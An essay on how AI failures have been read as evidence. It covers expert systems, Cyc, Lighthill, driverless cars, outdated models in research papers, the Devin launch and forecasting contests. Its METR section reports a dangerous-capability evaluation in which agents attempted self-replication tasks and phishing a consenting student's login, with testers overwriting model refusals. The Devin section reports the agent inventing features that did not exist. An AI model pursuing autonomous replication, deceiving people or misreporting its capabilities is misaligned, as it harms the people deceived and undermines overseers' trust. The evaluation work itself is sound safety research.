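In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the use their designers intended and usually can't recognise their own limits. When a user entered cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably have died of dehydration first. MYCIN had rules about bacteria, symptoms and drugs, but none about death. A doctor would notice the omission, and McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense.

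Stanford's researchers had planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they retired its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978, a year before the favourable test was published. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book on the project, they described the problems that suit such a system. The designers should be able to list the possible answers in advance, the facts should not change while the program reasons, and the vocabulary should be small enough to define completely. Few jobs meet these conditions for a whole working day.

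Even where the vocabulary was small, it kept changing. When doctors identified the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, somebody had to add it to MYCIN by hand, and until then the program would answer "unrecognized response". Digital had the same trouble on a larger scale because it kept bringing out new parts. Polit, one of the company's AI engineers, writes in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. The Digital staff who took over XCON needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it.

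*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, or about twelve every working day. Any change could upset a chain that ran through other rules. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital designed a new programming language and began to rewrite XCON.

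### The end of the boom

Japan's government had started its Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason with large bodies of knowledge. Fear of falling behind helped to increase American and British funding too. In June 1992 the *New York Times*, in a story that San José State University reprints, described the project as "fizzling to a close". It had cost $400 million, missed many of its goals and produced little that Japanese computer makers wanted. Its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that critics who had once called the project reckless now complained that it had not achieved its "grand goals".

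The American market had crashed earlier. Several firms sold Lisp machines, expensive computers built for the programming language that most American AI researchers used. Sales collapsed in 1987 because ordinary workstations could by then run the same programs for much less money. Many companies also gave up their expert systems when they saw what the upkeep cost.

These failures had different causes, and some are stronger evidence than others. The collapse of the Lisp machine is almost no evidence against rules, since a program reasons just as well on a cheaper computer. The upkeep of XCON is much stronger evidence, because the system was well funded, suited to its task, and run by staff who knew it well, yet each year's growth made the next year's changes harder. When a method runs into trouble under such good conditions, we can't blame a careless trial. Brittleness also appeared in one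 system after another, in both medicine and engineering, and better programming did not fix it.

So the collapse was good evidence against the method of writing down an expert's knowledge rule by rule, at least for work without clear boundaries. The method survived in work with clear boundaries, and companies still use hand-written rules to check tax returns and insurance claims, though hardly anybody calls that AI any more. The collapse was weak evidence about whether machines could do expert work at all, because it would have looked much the same whether or not another method was going to succeed thirty years later.

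### Cyc

One objection to this verdict is that expert systems had too few rules. A system that knew what cars and death are would not isolate a rusty car or leave a cholera patient to die, so writing down common sense as well might fix the problem. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who had taught at Stanford, spent almost forty years trying to do this, and as a result we know more about this way of rescuing a failed method than about most others.

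Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, describes the project as an expert system for everyday life. From 1984, his staff typed in facts that encyclopedias leave out, such as that people have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Lenat argued that a program needs such knowledge before it can learn from text. For example, in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. A reader can tell only by knowing something about police and demonstrators. Lenat therefore planned to "prime the pump" with about a million hand-written statements, after which Cyc would read and learn for itself, starting in the mid-1990s.

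Cyc had its million statements by 1995, and Lenat reported that the transition was close, but it didn't come. In 2001 he hoped for 100 million statements by 2007, which he thought was about as much as a typical person knows. In 2016 he declared the work largely done and looked for customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes one use, helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), the project reached about 30 million statements and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

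Cyc's costs make it hard to believe that its learning would have accelerated if it had reached 100 million statements instead of 30 million. If a system learns more easily the more it knows, each new statement should become far cheaper to add than the last. The cost per statement did fall, from about $5 in the 1990s to about 70 cents after 2015. But many industries achieve a sevenfold saving over several decades through practice, and by then Cyc's staff were often copying in business rules that a customer had already written down. The number of hand-written statements grew to thirty times what Lenat had first thought sufficient, with no sign of the acceleration he expected. Few failed methods have had such a generous second chance, though this was one design by one rather secretive company, which never entered Cyc in public tests.

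Lenat was right that a program needs common sense to understand ordinary sentences, but wrong about where it could come from. He wrote that statistics about which words occur together "do not resolve such questions", and that machine learning would probably never scale up. Language models now routinely resolve sentences like the one about the demonstrators, using knowledge they learned by predicting text. Lenat's view was a natural one in 1984, because he had seen learning programs fail for years and rule-based programs succeed.

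His case for explicit rules still has some support. Lenat and Marcus (2023) point out in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that language models produce plausible answers that may be false, while a chain of rules lets a user inspect every step. They propose combining the two. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) still want a broad store of knowledge like Cyc's. Both projects would use rules alongside learning, and Cyc's history is only weak evidence against that combination.

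### Lighthill's objections

Work on the search methods that came before expert systems had also collapsed. In 1972 the head of Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, for advice on which AI projects to fund. McCarthy notes in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill was famous for his work on the flow of fluids and claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. The council published his survey in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), along with replies from researchers including Donald Michie, who led work on robots at Edinburgh. Most British universities then lost government support for AI.

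Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, the study of the brain by computer, and a category in between, which included general-purpose robots. He thought this middle category had failed, and the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report* lists his main reasons. Robots that combined hand, eye and common sense were a complete disappointment, and chess programs played no better than human amateurs. Both suffered from what he called the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows so fast with the size of a problem that a general method never finishes.

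This was a mostly fair description of 1973. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead one more move by either player multiplies the work by about 35. Pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the choice, reduces that factor to about six at best. With pruning, a computer a thousand times as fast can look only about four moves further ahead, two for each side.

Looking four moves further ahead made chess programs much stronger. A chess program doesn't have to search to the end of the game, because it can estimate who is ahead by, for example, counting pieces. More computation therefore helped chess programs, while it hardly helped the agents of 2017 that clicked at random and got no credit for a half-completed form. A chess program called Belle reached master level in 1983. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined some 200 million positions a second, beat the world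 champion, Garry Kasparov. Faster hardware was the main reason the objection, by then 24 years old, no longer held for chess. In Go, where a player has about 250 moves to choose from and counting stones is a poor way to estimate who is ahead, the combinatorial explosion remained an obstacle until 2016, when AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out the few moves worth examining.

The objection about robots lasted for half a century. In 2023 Google DeepMind trained RT-2, a model that controls a robot arm, on text and pictures from the internet as well as on records of robots at work. RT-2 could follow some instructions about objects that were not in its robot training data. Much of the missing common sense thus came from pretraining, which nobody in 1973 could have identified as what was needed.

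Lighthill's observations were sounder than his forecast. He expected that within 25 years the outer two categories would merge into engineering and biology, and that researchers would abandon the middle one. This required him to assume that nobody would find a way around the combinatorial explosion, and his survey of failed programs contained almost no evidence about that. But he was right that general search had to be combined with knowledge about the particular problem. The builders of expert systems took the same view, and for a few years they seemed to have proved it.

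### The first-step fallacy

Lighthill was reacting to researchers' predictions as well as to their programs. In 1956 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell presented the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. The next year Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would win the world chess championship and that one would find and prove a theorem that mathematicians would consider important. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

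The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent much of his career on what he saw as the error here, the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, credits the name to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People who commit the fallacy treat an early success as a known fraction of the distance to the goal, and conclude that more of the same must eventually get them there. But climbing a hill brings you closer to the sky without giving you any reason to expect to reach it by climbing. A reviewer of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books agreed that small early successes had repeatedly led to overconfidence.

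A first success shows that some progress toward a goal is possible, but not how much work remains. The Logic Theorist proved theorems by searching among a few rules for rewriting formulas. Nobody could tell from its success whether a new theorem would need ten times as much searching, a billion times as much, or a different method.

Yet some first steps do lead on. Langley's unpiloted model of 1896 really was a step towards the Wrights' flight. Simon's chess prediction came true after forty years instead of ten, through a refined form of the tree search that programs were already using in the 1950s. A computer program also proved a conjecture in algebra in 1996 that had defeated mathematicians for about sixty years, and by 2026 nobody could deny that AI finds important theorems. Dreyfus had his own brush with this. In 1965 he mocked the chess programs of the day, which a ten-year-old could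 beat, and in 1967 he lost to a new one. (He always insisted that he had only described the existing programs.)

Chess differed from the Logic Theorist's other supposed consequences because people could measure how far programs were from the best human players. Chess players have ratings, and so did the programs that entered their tournaments. The best program had a rating of roughly 1,500 in the late 1960s, and Belle reached about 2,250 in 1983, a gain of some 47 points a year. Kasparov's rating was about 2,800, so a forecaster in 1983 who extended the line would have expected a program to equal the world champion around 1995, two years before one did.

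Cyc's staff also had a number that rose every year, but it counted what they had put into Cyc rather than what Cyc could do. The same is true of the number of rules in XCON. Such figures can rise for decades without the system becoming more capable.

### Driverless cars, 2005 to 2015

Self-driving cars repeated this history within twenty years, and their case is better documented. In March 2004 the Pentagon's DARPA offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert by itself. The best entry got about seven miles. Anyone who wrote off the idea after that race was proved wrong nineteen months later, in October 2005, when five vehicles completed a similar course of 132 miles. Stanford's car, Stanley, won.

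In 2007 six vehicles finished a course through mock city streets. Google hired many of the engineers behind them, and in 2010 it revealed that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with someone at the wheel ready to take over. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car that had no steering wheel.

These were real achievements, and each ruled out some pessimistic views, but they were poor evidence about when such cars would be ready for everyone. American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once in 500,000 miles. A car that safe would complete a ten-mile ride without a crash 99.998% of the time, and one that crashed fifty times as often, once in 10,000 miles, would still do so 99.9% of the time. The likelihood ratio between the two is about 1.001, so watching a successful ride should barely change a viewer's opinion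 about whether the car is as safe as a person or fifty times worse. Showing with 95% confidence that a car crashes no more often than people do takes about 1.5 million miles without a crash and without anyone ready to grab the wheel.

The people who made the forecasts knew far more than the public did, but many of them were hardly more cautious.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
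| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars within five years | Public trial in Phoenix in 2017 with a safety driver, open service without one in October 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels, in large numbers, for ride services in 2021 | Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | A very small share in 2021 |
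| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla's first paid robotaxi rides in June 2025, with an employee on board |

Brin predicted that a service would exist, and he was off by three years at most. The other forecasts were about how many cars there would be. A demonstration is mainly evidence about whether a service can exist, since one working car proves that such a car can work, while deploying a million depends on rare events, costs and regulators.

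### The swing to pessimism

A rare event occurred in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had made no provision for people who cross away from a crossing, much as MYCIN's designers had made none for death. The employee at the wheel was looking at a phone.

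In 2020 Uber gave its self-driving division to a smaller company, along with $400 million. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint venture, and Ford's chief executive said that profitable self-driving cars at scale were a long way off. A year later a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured pedestrian about twenty feet in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. By then people often said that the whole effort had been a mistake.

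Argo's closure was only weak evidence about whether driverless cars would succeed. Suppose somebody in 2022 thought there was a 50% chance that at least one company would run a large driverless service in American cities by 2026. If one was going to, most of its competitors would probably still drop out, as happens in most new industries, so the chance of Argo closing might have been 70%. If none was going to, it might have been 90%. The closure should then have lowered the estimate from 50% to 44%. Waymo, as Google's project was now called, had been carrying paying passengers around Phoenix for two years with nobody at the wheel, which was much more informative than Argo's closure but was already known.

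Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023. By February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 a week in six American metropolitan areas. In China, Baidu's driverless service had reached 250,000 a week in October 2025. That is a lot for a technology that many had given up on, but far less than was forecast in 2016. Lyft's drivers alone gave about 16 million rides a week in 2024, roughly forty times as many as Waymo in early 2026.

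Waymo reports that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The company did this analysis itself, but an earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re, based on liability claims over 25 million miles, found a similar reduction in injury claims. Deaths are harder to compare. At the average American rate, human drivers would have been involved in only one or two fatal crashes over 127 million miles, so chance could easily hide a difference in either direction.

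Self-driving cars still have some of the brittleness of earlier systems. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked the streets. That same month, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. Waymo also keeps its problem manageable, much as MYCIN's designers did, by working only in areas it has mapped in detail and letting cars ask remote staff for advice when they are unsure.

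The enthusiasts of 2015 and the pessimists of 2022 were often different people, but they made the same error. Each group moved its forecast by a decade or more because of a single striking event that was nearly as likely if the other group was right. Both would have done better to use the reports California required from companies on how often a human driver had to take over during tests. Google's cars averaged one intervention every 1,244 miles in the report for 2015, and Waymo's averaged one every 29,945 miles in 2020. The distance doubled about every thirteen months, and at that pace it would have reached 500,000 miles, the distance between human drivers' crashes, in about 2024.

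This falls in the year Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone, but that is partly luck. Companies had some freedom to decide which interventions to report, test routes changed from year to year, and most interventions would not have ended in a crash. Still, anyone who knew these figures in 2020 had good reason to doubt both that a million robotaxis were about to appear and that the cars were making no progress.

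## How failures are reported

Anyone could look up the companies' own test figures in the reports that California required. Forecasters seldom have such a direct source. They usually hear of a failure from a headline, a paper's abstract or a later paper that cites it, and the account loses some detail at each step.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives an invented example of how a finding about one small model can become a claim about all AI, even when everyone involved behaves more or less reasonably. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, on clinical diagnosis. The model gets no worked examples, no tools, no web search and no chance to reason before it answers, and it does badly. The researchers don't record which version they used, and they write in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical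 diagnosis", and a doctor who reads the story concludes that AI can't do it.

### Which models researchers test

To find out how common this is, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 112,303 records and kept 18,574 papers that measured how well a named model did on practical tasks, such as answering medical or legal questions. A language model sorted the papers, and two people checked a sample. They then compared the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

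For this, they used Epoch AI's capability index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. In the audit's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, a difference of 7.9 points. METR's time horizon rose about sixfold between the same two models.

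The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available, a gap about a third larger than the one in this example. Only about one paper in six tested the best model. The gap widened by about 4 points a year. The best models gained about 12.5 points a year, and the models researchers tested improved only about two thirds as fast. In early 2026, researchers still tested GPT-4o, released in May 2024, more often than any other model.

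About half of the abstracts (52.5%) drew a conclusion about AI or language models in general, and such conclusions were becoming more common. Few papers gave the model's settings. Where the model had a reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether it was on. One model can score very differently under different settings, so readers can't judge how good a test was if the paper omits them.

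The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18% of the papers with a readable full text stated when the test took place. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead shrank the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who state a date may also be more careful than most in other ways, so the typical gap is probably larger than 3.52 points, but it could be well below 10.

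Even the smaller figure should worry a forecaster, because it measures the gap on the day of the test, and the gap grows by 12.5 points a year. Somebody who reads one of these papers a year after the test is reading about a model about 16 points behind the best, or 23 points using the larger figure.

Gringras and Salahshoor had also predicted that papers with negative conclusions would test older models than papers with positive ones, but they couldn't establish this. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.79 to +0.20, so successes and failures seem to be about equally out of date. The delay still misleads readers more about failures, because a much better model can very probably pass a test that an old model passes, but may also pass one that the old model fails. Papers that lag behind the best models will therefore make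 AI look weaker than it is, even if nobody intends this.

As Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge, none of this shows that a particular conclusion is wrong. They did not repeat any of the tests, and the best model with every setting switched on might also have failed.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the best current models can do some task, then reads in a headline that AI has failed at it. With the numbers from the AutoGPT examples, the estimate should fall to 17% if the test had a 0.2 chance of missing the ability, which is plausible for one of the best models, but only to 45% if the chance was 0.8, which is plausible for an older one. A reader who doesn't know which model was tested, and uses the audit's figure of one in six, should end up at about 42%. Finding out which model it was can therefore change the estimate more than the headline did.

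### Bowman on underclaiming

Before ChatGPT was released, Bowman (2022) argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers who study language processing often made the field's best systems sound weaker than they were. He called this underclaiming and traced several such claims back to their sources.

In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested programs that answer questions about a paragraph. They added a distracting sentence to each paragraph, which fooled the programs but not people. The best program's score fell from 81 out of 100 to 39. In 2020, an award-winning paper by Tal Linzen cited this result to support its claim that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably, and unlike humans, on unfamiliar kinds of data. But the 2017 programs came before pretraining. Bowman points out that XLNet, a pretrained model from 2019, scored 69 on the altered paragraphs, so half of the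 errors had gone by then.

Linzen's general point still held in a weaker form, since XLNet scored 89 on the original paragraphs but lost 20 points to a trick that doesn't fool people. Two years earlier, the loss had been 42 points. A forecaster would most want to know about that improvement but could not have learned of it from the citation.

Bowman also looked at ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None studied a model newer than the summer of 2019, and half studied only BERT, which Google released in 2018. On a test with sentences like Lenat's about the police and the demonstrators, BERT did slightly worse than chance. DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have used instead with little extra work, got 96% right.

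Reports of old failures also tend to go uncorrected. Bowman notes that researchers deliberately reproduce successes with each new generation of models but seldom retest failures, so nobody may notice when newer models no longer fail.

Researchers sometimes make a benchmark harder by asking people to write questions that a particular model gets wrong, and keeping only those. That model will score zero even if it rarely makes mistakes, and similar models will also do badly. Such tests can be useful for comparing models, but a low score on one doesn't show how often a model fails in ordinary use.

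As a remedy, Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it or a model like it.

Bowman attributed underclaiming largely to a well-meant reaction against hype. Other readers accepted his examples but replied that academics understate earlier work in every field, including those that nobody hypes. Authors want their new method to look like a big improvement and the problem it solves to look serious, and they often copy old citations without checking them. One of the papers he criticised cites the 2017 result as a weakness of earlier models and then offers a method meant to fix it, so it probably wasn't trying to dampen enthusiasm. Delphi's developers reported that their 2021 model for judging moral questions was about 91% accurate, compared with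 52% for GPT-3. GPT-3 scored about 84% when they put a few examples in the prompt, but they left that out of the abstract.

The reply seems right about many of these cases. It also fits Gringras and Salahshoor's results, because if researchers had chosen old models to make AI look less capable, the negative papers should have lagged further behind, and they did not. Forecasters should therefore be most suspicious of failures by the comparison model in a paper that announces something new, since the researchers had little reason to get the best out of that model.

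### The launch of Devin

Companies that sell AI have the opposite incentive. In March 2024 a start-up called Cognition presented its agent Devin in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024). The announcement said Devin could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions" and showed it at work on seven examples, including a job from Upwork, a website where customers hire freelancers. Cognition also had investors to impress, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs* pointed out that it announced $21 million in new funding at the same time.

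Wu did not say how many tasks Devin attempted to produce seven good examples. He did report that it solved 13.86% of the problems it tried on SWE-bench, the collection of real bug reports. An agent with that success rate needs about 50 attempts to produce seven successes, while one that succeeds 90% of the time needs about eight. Viewers would see the same seven videos either way, so they couldn't use them to tell the two agents apart.

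The Upwork video may have shown even less than it seemed to. 80 Level's *First AI Software Engineer Creators Are Accused of Lying* describes a detailed criticism of the video by the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs a month later. According to the critics, the customer had asked for instructions on setting up a program, not for code, and Devin spent part of the video fixing errors in files it had apparently written itself.

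The benchmark result was much better evidence. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) says that Devin attempted 570 randomly chosen problems, with 45 minutes for each, and solved 79. Cognition published all of Devin's changes and discussed two of its failures in detail. The announcement's comparison was too flattering, because it set Devin's 13.86% against a previous best of 1.96% from a model that could neither explore the files nor run the code. The best earlier model had reached 4.80% when given the right files, and Cognition conceded that neither figure was strictly comparable. Still, readers could see from Devin's own score that it failed about six times out of seven.

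Few people could try Devin at first outside the company that made it. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) describe giving it a month of real work at their research lab, Answer.AI. Devin did the first two tasks well, and a reviewer who stopped there would have reported a success rate of 100%. It copied data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet, and it built a program for tracking the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn while Whitaker gave it instructions by phone.

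Of the 20 tasks the testers gave Devin, 3 succeeded, 14 failed and 3 were inconclusive. When they asked it to set up several applications in a way that the hosting service did not allow, Devin spent more than a day trying and made up features that did not exist. One tester worked for several hours on Devin's attempts to add a feature, then gave up and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes. The testers could not predict which tasks would succeed, so they had to check everything.

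Three out of 20 is 15%, almost the same as Devin's score on SWE-bench. The match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and a sample of 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 38%. But people who were surprised by the result had based their expectations on the videos instead of the benchmark.

The test had its own bias, since at least three of the failures involved nbdev, an unusual programming tool that Answer.AI relies on. A team that used more common tools might have had better results. News coverage soon left out such details. Tangermann wrote in *Blame Devin*, an article on the news site Futurism, that researchers had found Devin "astonishingly bad at its job". The article does give the number of tasks, but its opening presents an informal trial by three colleagues as a research finding. In less than a year, both kinds of distortion had appeared in reports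 about Devin.

A developer at another company, Liquid AI, got a similar result in *Testing Devin* (December 2024). Devin fully completed one task out of ten and partly completed another, for $212. Four months later, in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same developer compared using Devin to having three to five interns per engineer. Devin may have improved, or the developer may have learned which tasks to give it. Either way, a forecaster who quoted the December test in the summer of 2025 would have been quoting a view the developer no longer held.

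Readers can assess a company's demonstration much as they would a failure reported by an academic, by asking who chose the tasks and how many attempts were made. Epoch AI takes a similar approach with its index. It acknowledges that developers may publish only their best scores, so it also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent rankings, which publish results even when a model does poorly.

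### Whose mistakes people remember

As time passes, forecasters also hear more about skeptics who were wrong than about those who were right. People remember those who scoffed at Langley because the scoffers were wrong. Anyone who doubted in 1984 that Cyc would ever learn by reading was right, but that story is less interesting to retell.

Suppose sceptics dismiss 100 new technologies, and 10 of these eventually work. If people retell half of the mistaken dismissals but only 1% of the 90 correct ones, they will retell about six stories, and the sceptic will be wrong in five of them. Someone who knows only these stories will think sceptics are nearly always wrong, although they were right nine times out of ten.

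The same effect applies to enthusiasts. Simon's forecast that machines would do any human work by 1985 is famous because it failed, and so is Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis. Few people remember a correct forecast of steady progress. Each side can therefore list many of the other's real mistakes, but these lists don't show how often either side is wrong.

*The Social Construction*, a set of university notes on the study of technology, advises including technologies that failed, because it is otherwise hard to see how a technology comes to count as a success. This is difficult to do afterwards, since the companies behind failed products close and their records disappear. It is easier to make the list before anyone knows the outcomes, for example by recording every project that a funder supports in a given year and checking on all of them a decade later. Surveys that ask experts to predict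 dates work the same way, because they preserve the unremarkable predictions as well as the embarrassing ones.

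## What forecasters made of early failures

In 2023 METR, then known as ARC Evals, ran one of the first careful tests of AI agents and wrote down what it thought their failures implied. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave 12 tasks to four agents, three running on GPT-4 and one on Claude. They wanted to know how close such agents were to surviving on their own by earning money, renting computers, installing copies of themselves and changing plans when something went wrong. All the tasks were easier than surviving independently. One was to find a password in a set of files, and another was to trick a student, who had agreed to take part, into giving up a university login.

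Each agent had one attempt at each task. Only 9 of the 48 attempts succeeded, all on four tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, listing the top news stories and looking up an election result. One agent took more than a hundred actions trying to get the student's login. It researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing copy of the login page from its own written summary, and finally clicked the wrong part of a web-hosting company's sign-up form repeatedly.

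When a model refused a step on principle, the testers replaced the refusal with a statement that the model would go ahead, and they stepped in when their browsing tool broke. The remaining failures were therefore better evidence about GPT-4 than AutoGPT's were. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the four agents were far from able to survive on their own. But they called the results "not adequate to rule out" that near-future agents could, because scaffolds might improve, developers could train the models further, and the next models would be larger.

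This caution has held up. Most of the eight tasks that no agent completed in 2023, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet or installing a small language model on a rented server, would take a skilled person less than a day, and the agents of 2026 often finish software tasks of that length. (Surviving on their own is harder, so finishing these tasks wouldn't show that agents can do it.)

But "We can't rule it out" was also easy to get right, because it gave no date or probability. It would have been just as correct if capable agents had arrived in 2045. A more specific guess did less well. More than half of one agent's failures ended in a repetitive loop, and Kinniment and colleagues thought such loops "unlikely to improve predictably" with scale. They knew of no evidence that results on tests like theirs improve smoothly as models grow, though in their 2023 paper they suggested looking for such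 a trend across a larger set of tasks. METR later found that the length of tasks agents can do had grown fairly steadily for years, though both scale and further training contributed.

### Forecasts that were too low

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a site that rewards people for accurate probabilities. One question was about MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them, and somebody had called the set pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and about 52% by 2025. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, far above the range they had thought 90% likely to contain it.

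That record came from Minerva, which Google published on the last day that counted. If Google had published it a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the forecasters also guessed too low on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and did so again a year later, when they expected 72.5% and the best model got 86.4%.

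Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, also scored his own predictions for June 2023. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, so he was close on both. He had started by listing possible fixes for the models' failures, such as further training on mathematics, better prompts and better ways of choosing among several answers, and guessing how many points each would add. He found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points on MATH, and the actual gain was 19. Some of his reasons were wrong, since he forgot that larger models usually train on more data too. But the list gave him a reason to expect a large gain, which the models' earlier score alone could not have done.

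*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, says machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year. The comparison doesn't really show that, because Steinhardt's impression of the experts in the first year came from hallway conversations, while the second-year experts had entered a formal tournament with some money at stake. The second-year group may just have been different people taking more care.

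That tournament brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong general forecasting records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. The experts and superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 21% and 9% on MATH, 25% and 7% on MMLU, and 44% and 20% on a reading test called QuALITY.

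Each of the four results was between 2 and 4 times more probable on the experts' forecasts than on the superforecasters'. Together, the four probably favour the experts by not much more than that, because the same few advances in language models lay behind all of them. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together makes the results look about 65 times more probable on the experts' forecasts, but this wrongly treats the results as independent. Across all 38 questions that had answers, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

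Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, underestimated agents even though she was looking at their successes. In January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, she predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In early March, after METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, she judged her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

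Cotra traced the error to her choice of trend. The doubling time for 2019 to 2025 implied about 16 hours by the end of 2026, the faster one since 2024 implied 43, and the one for 2025 alone implied 54. She had mostly relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, and thought it would have been better to use only the previous year's trend. The measurement that changed her mind was very uncertain, but Opus 4.6 had also succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Growth from 12 hours in February at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would reach just under 100 hours at the end of December, close to her revised guess.

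### Forecasts that were too high

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, and at the end of the year it was 80.9%, still below the mid-year forecast.

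*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Weighting them all equally gives a mean of 75%, but nearly half of them were about computation. Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown in the published graph, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace in a corrected version. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than the scenario predicted.

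Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a wider comparison, using a survey of 421 people who predicted, at around the end of 2024, several results for the end of 2025. These included results on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking contests, and FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The respondents were mostly readers of a newsletter and followers on X, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so one might expect their forecasts to be too high.

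| What they forecast | Who and when | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising deliberately altered images, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
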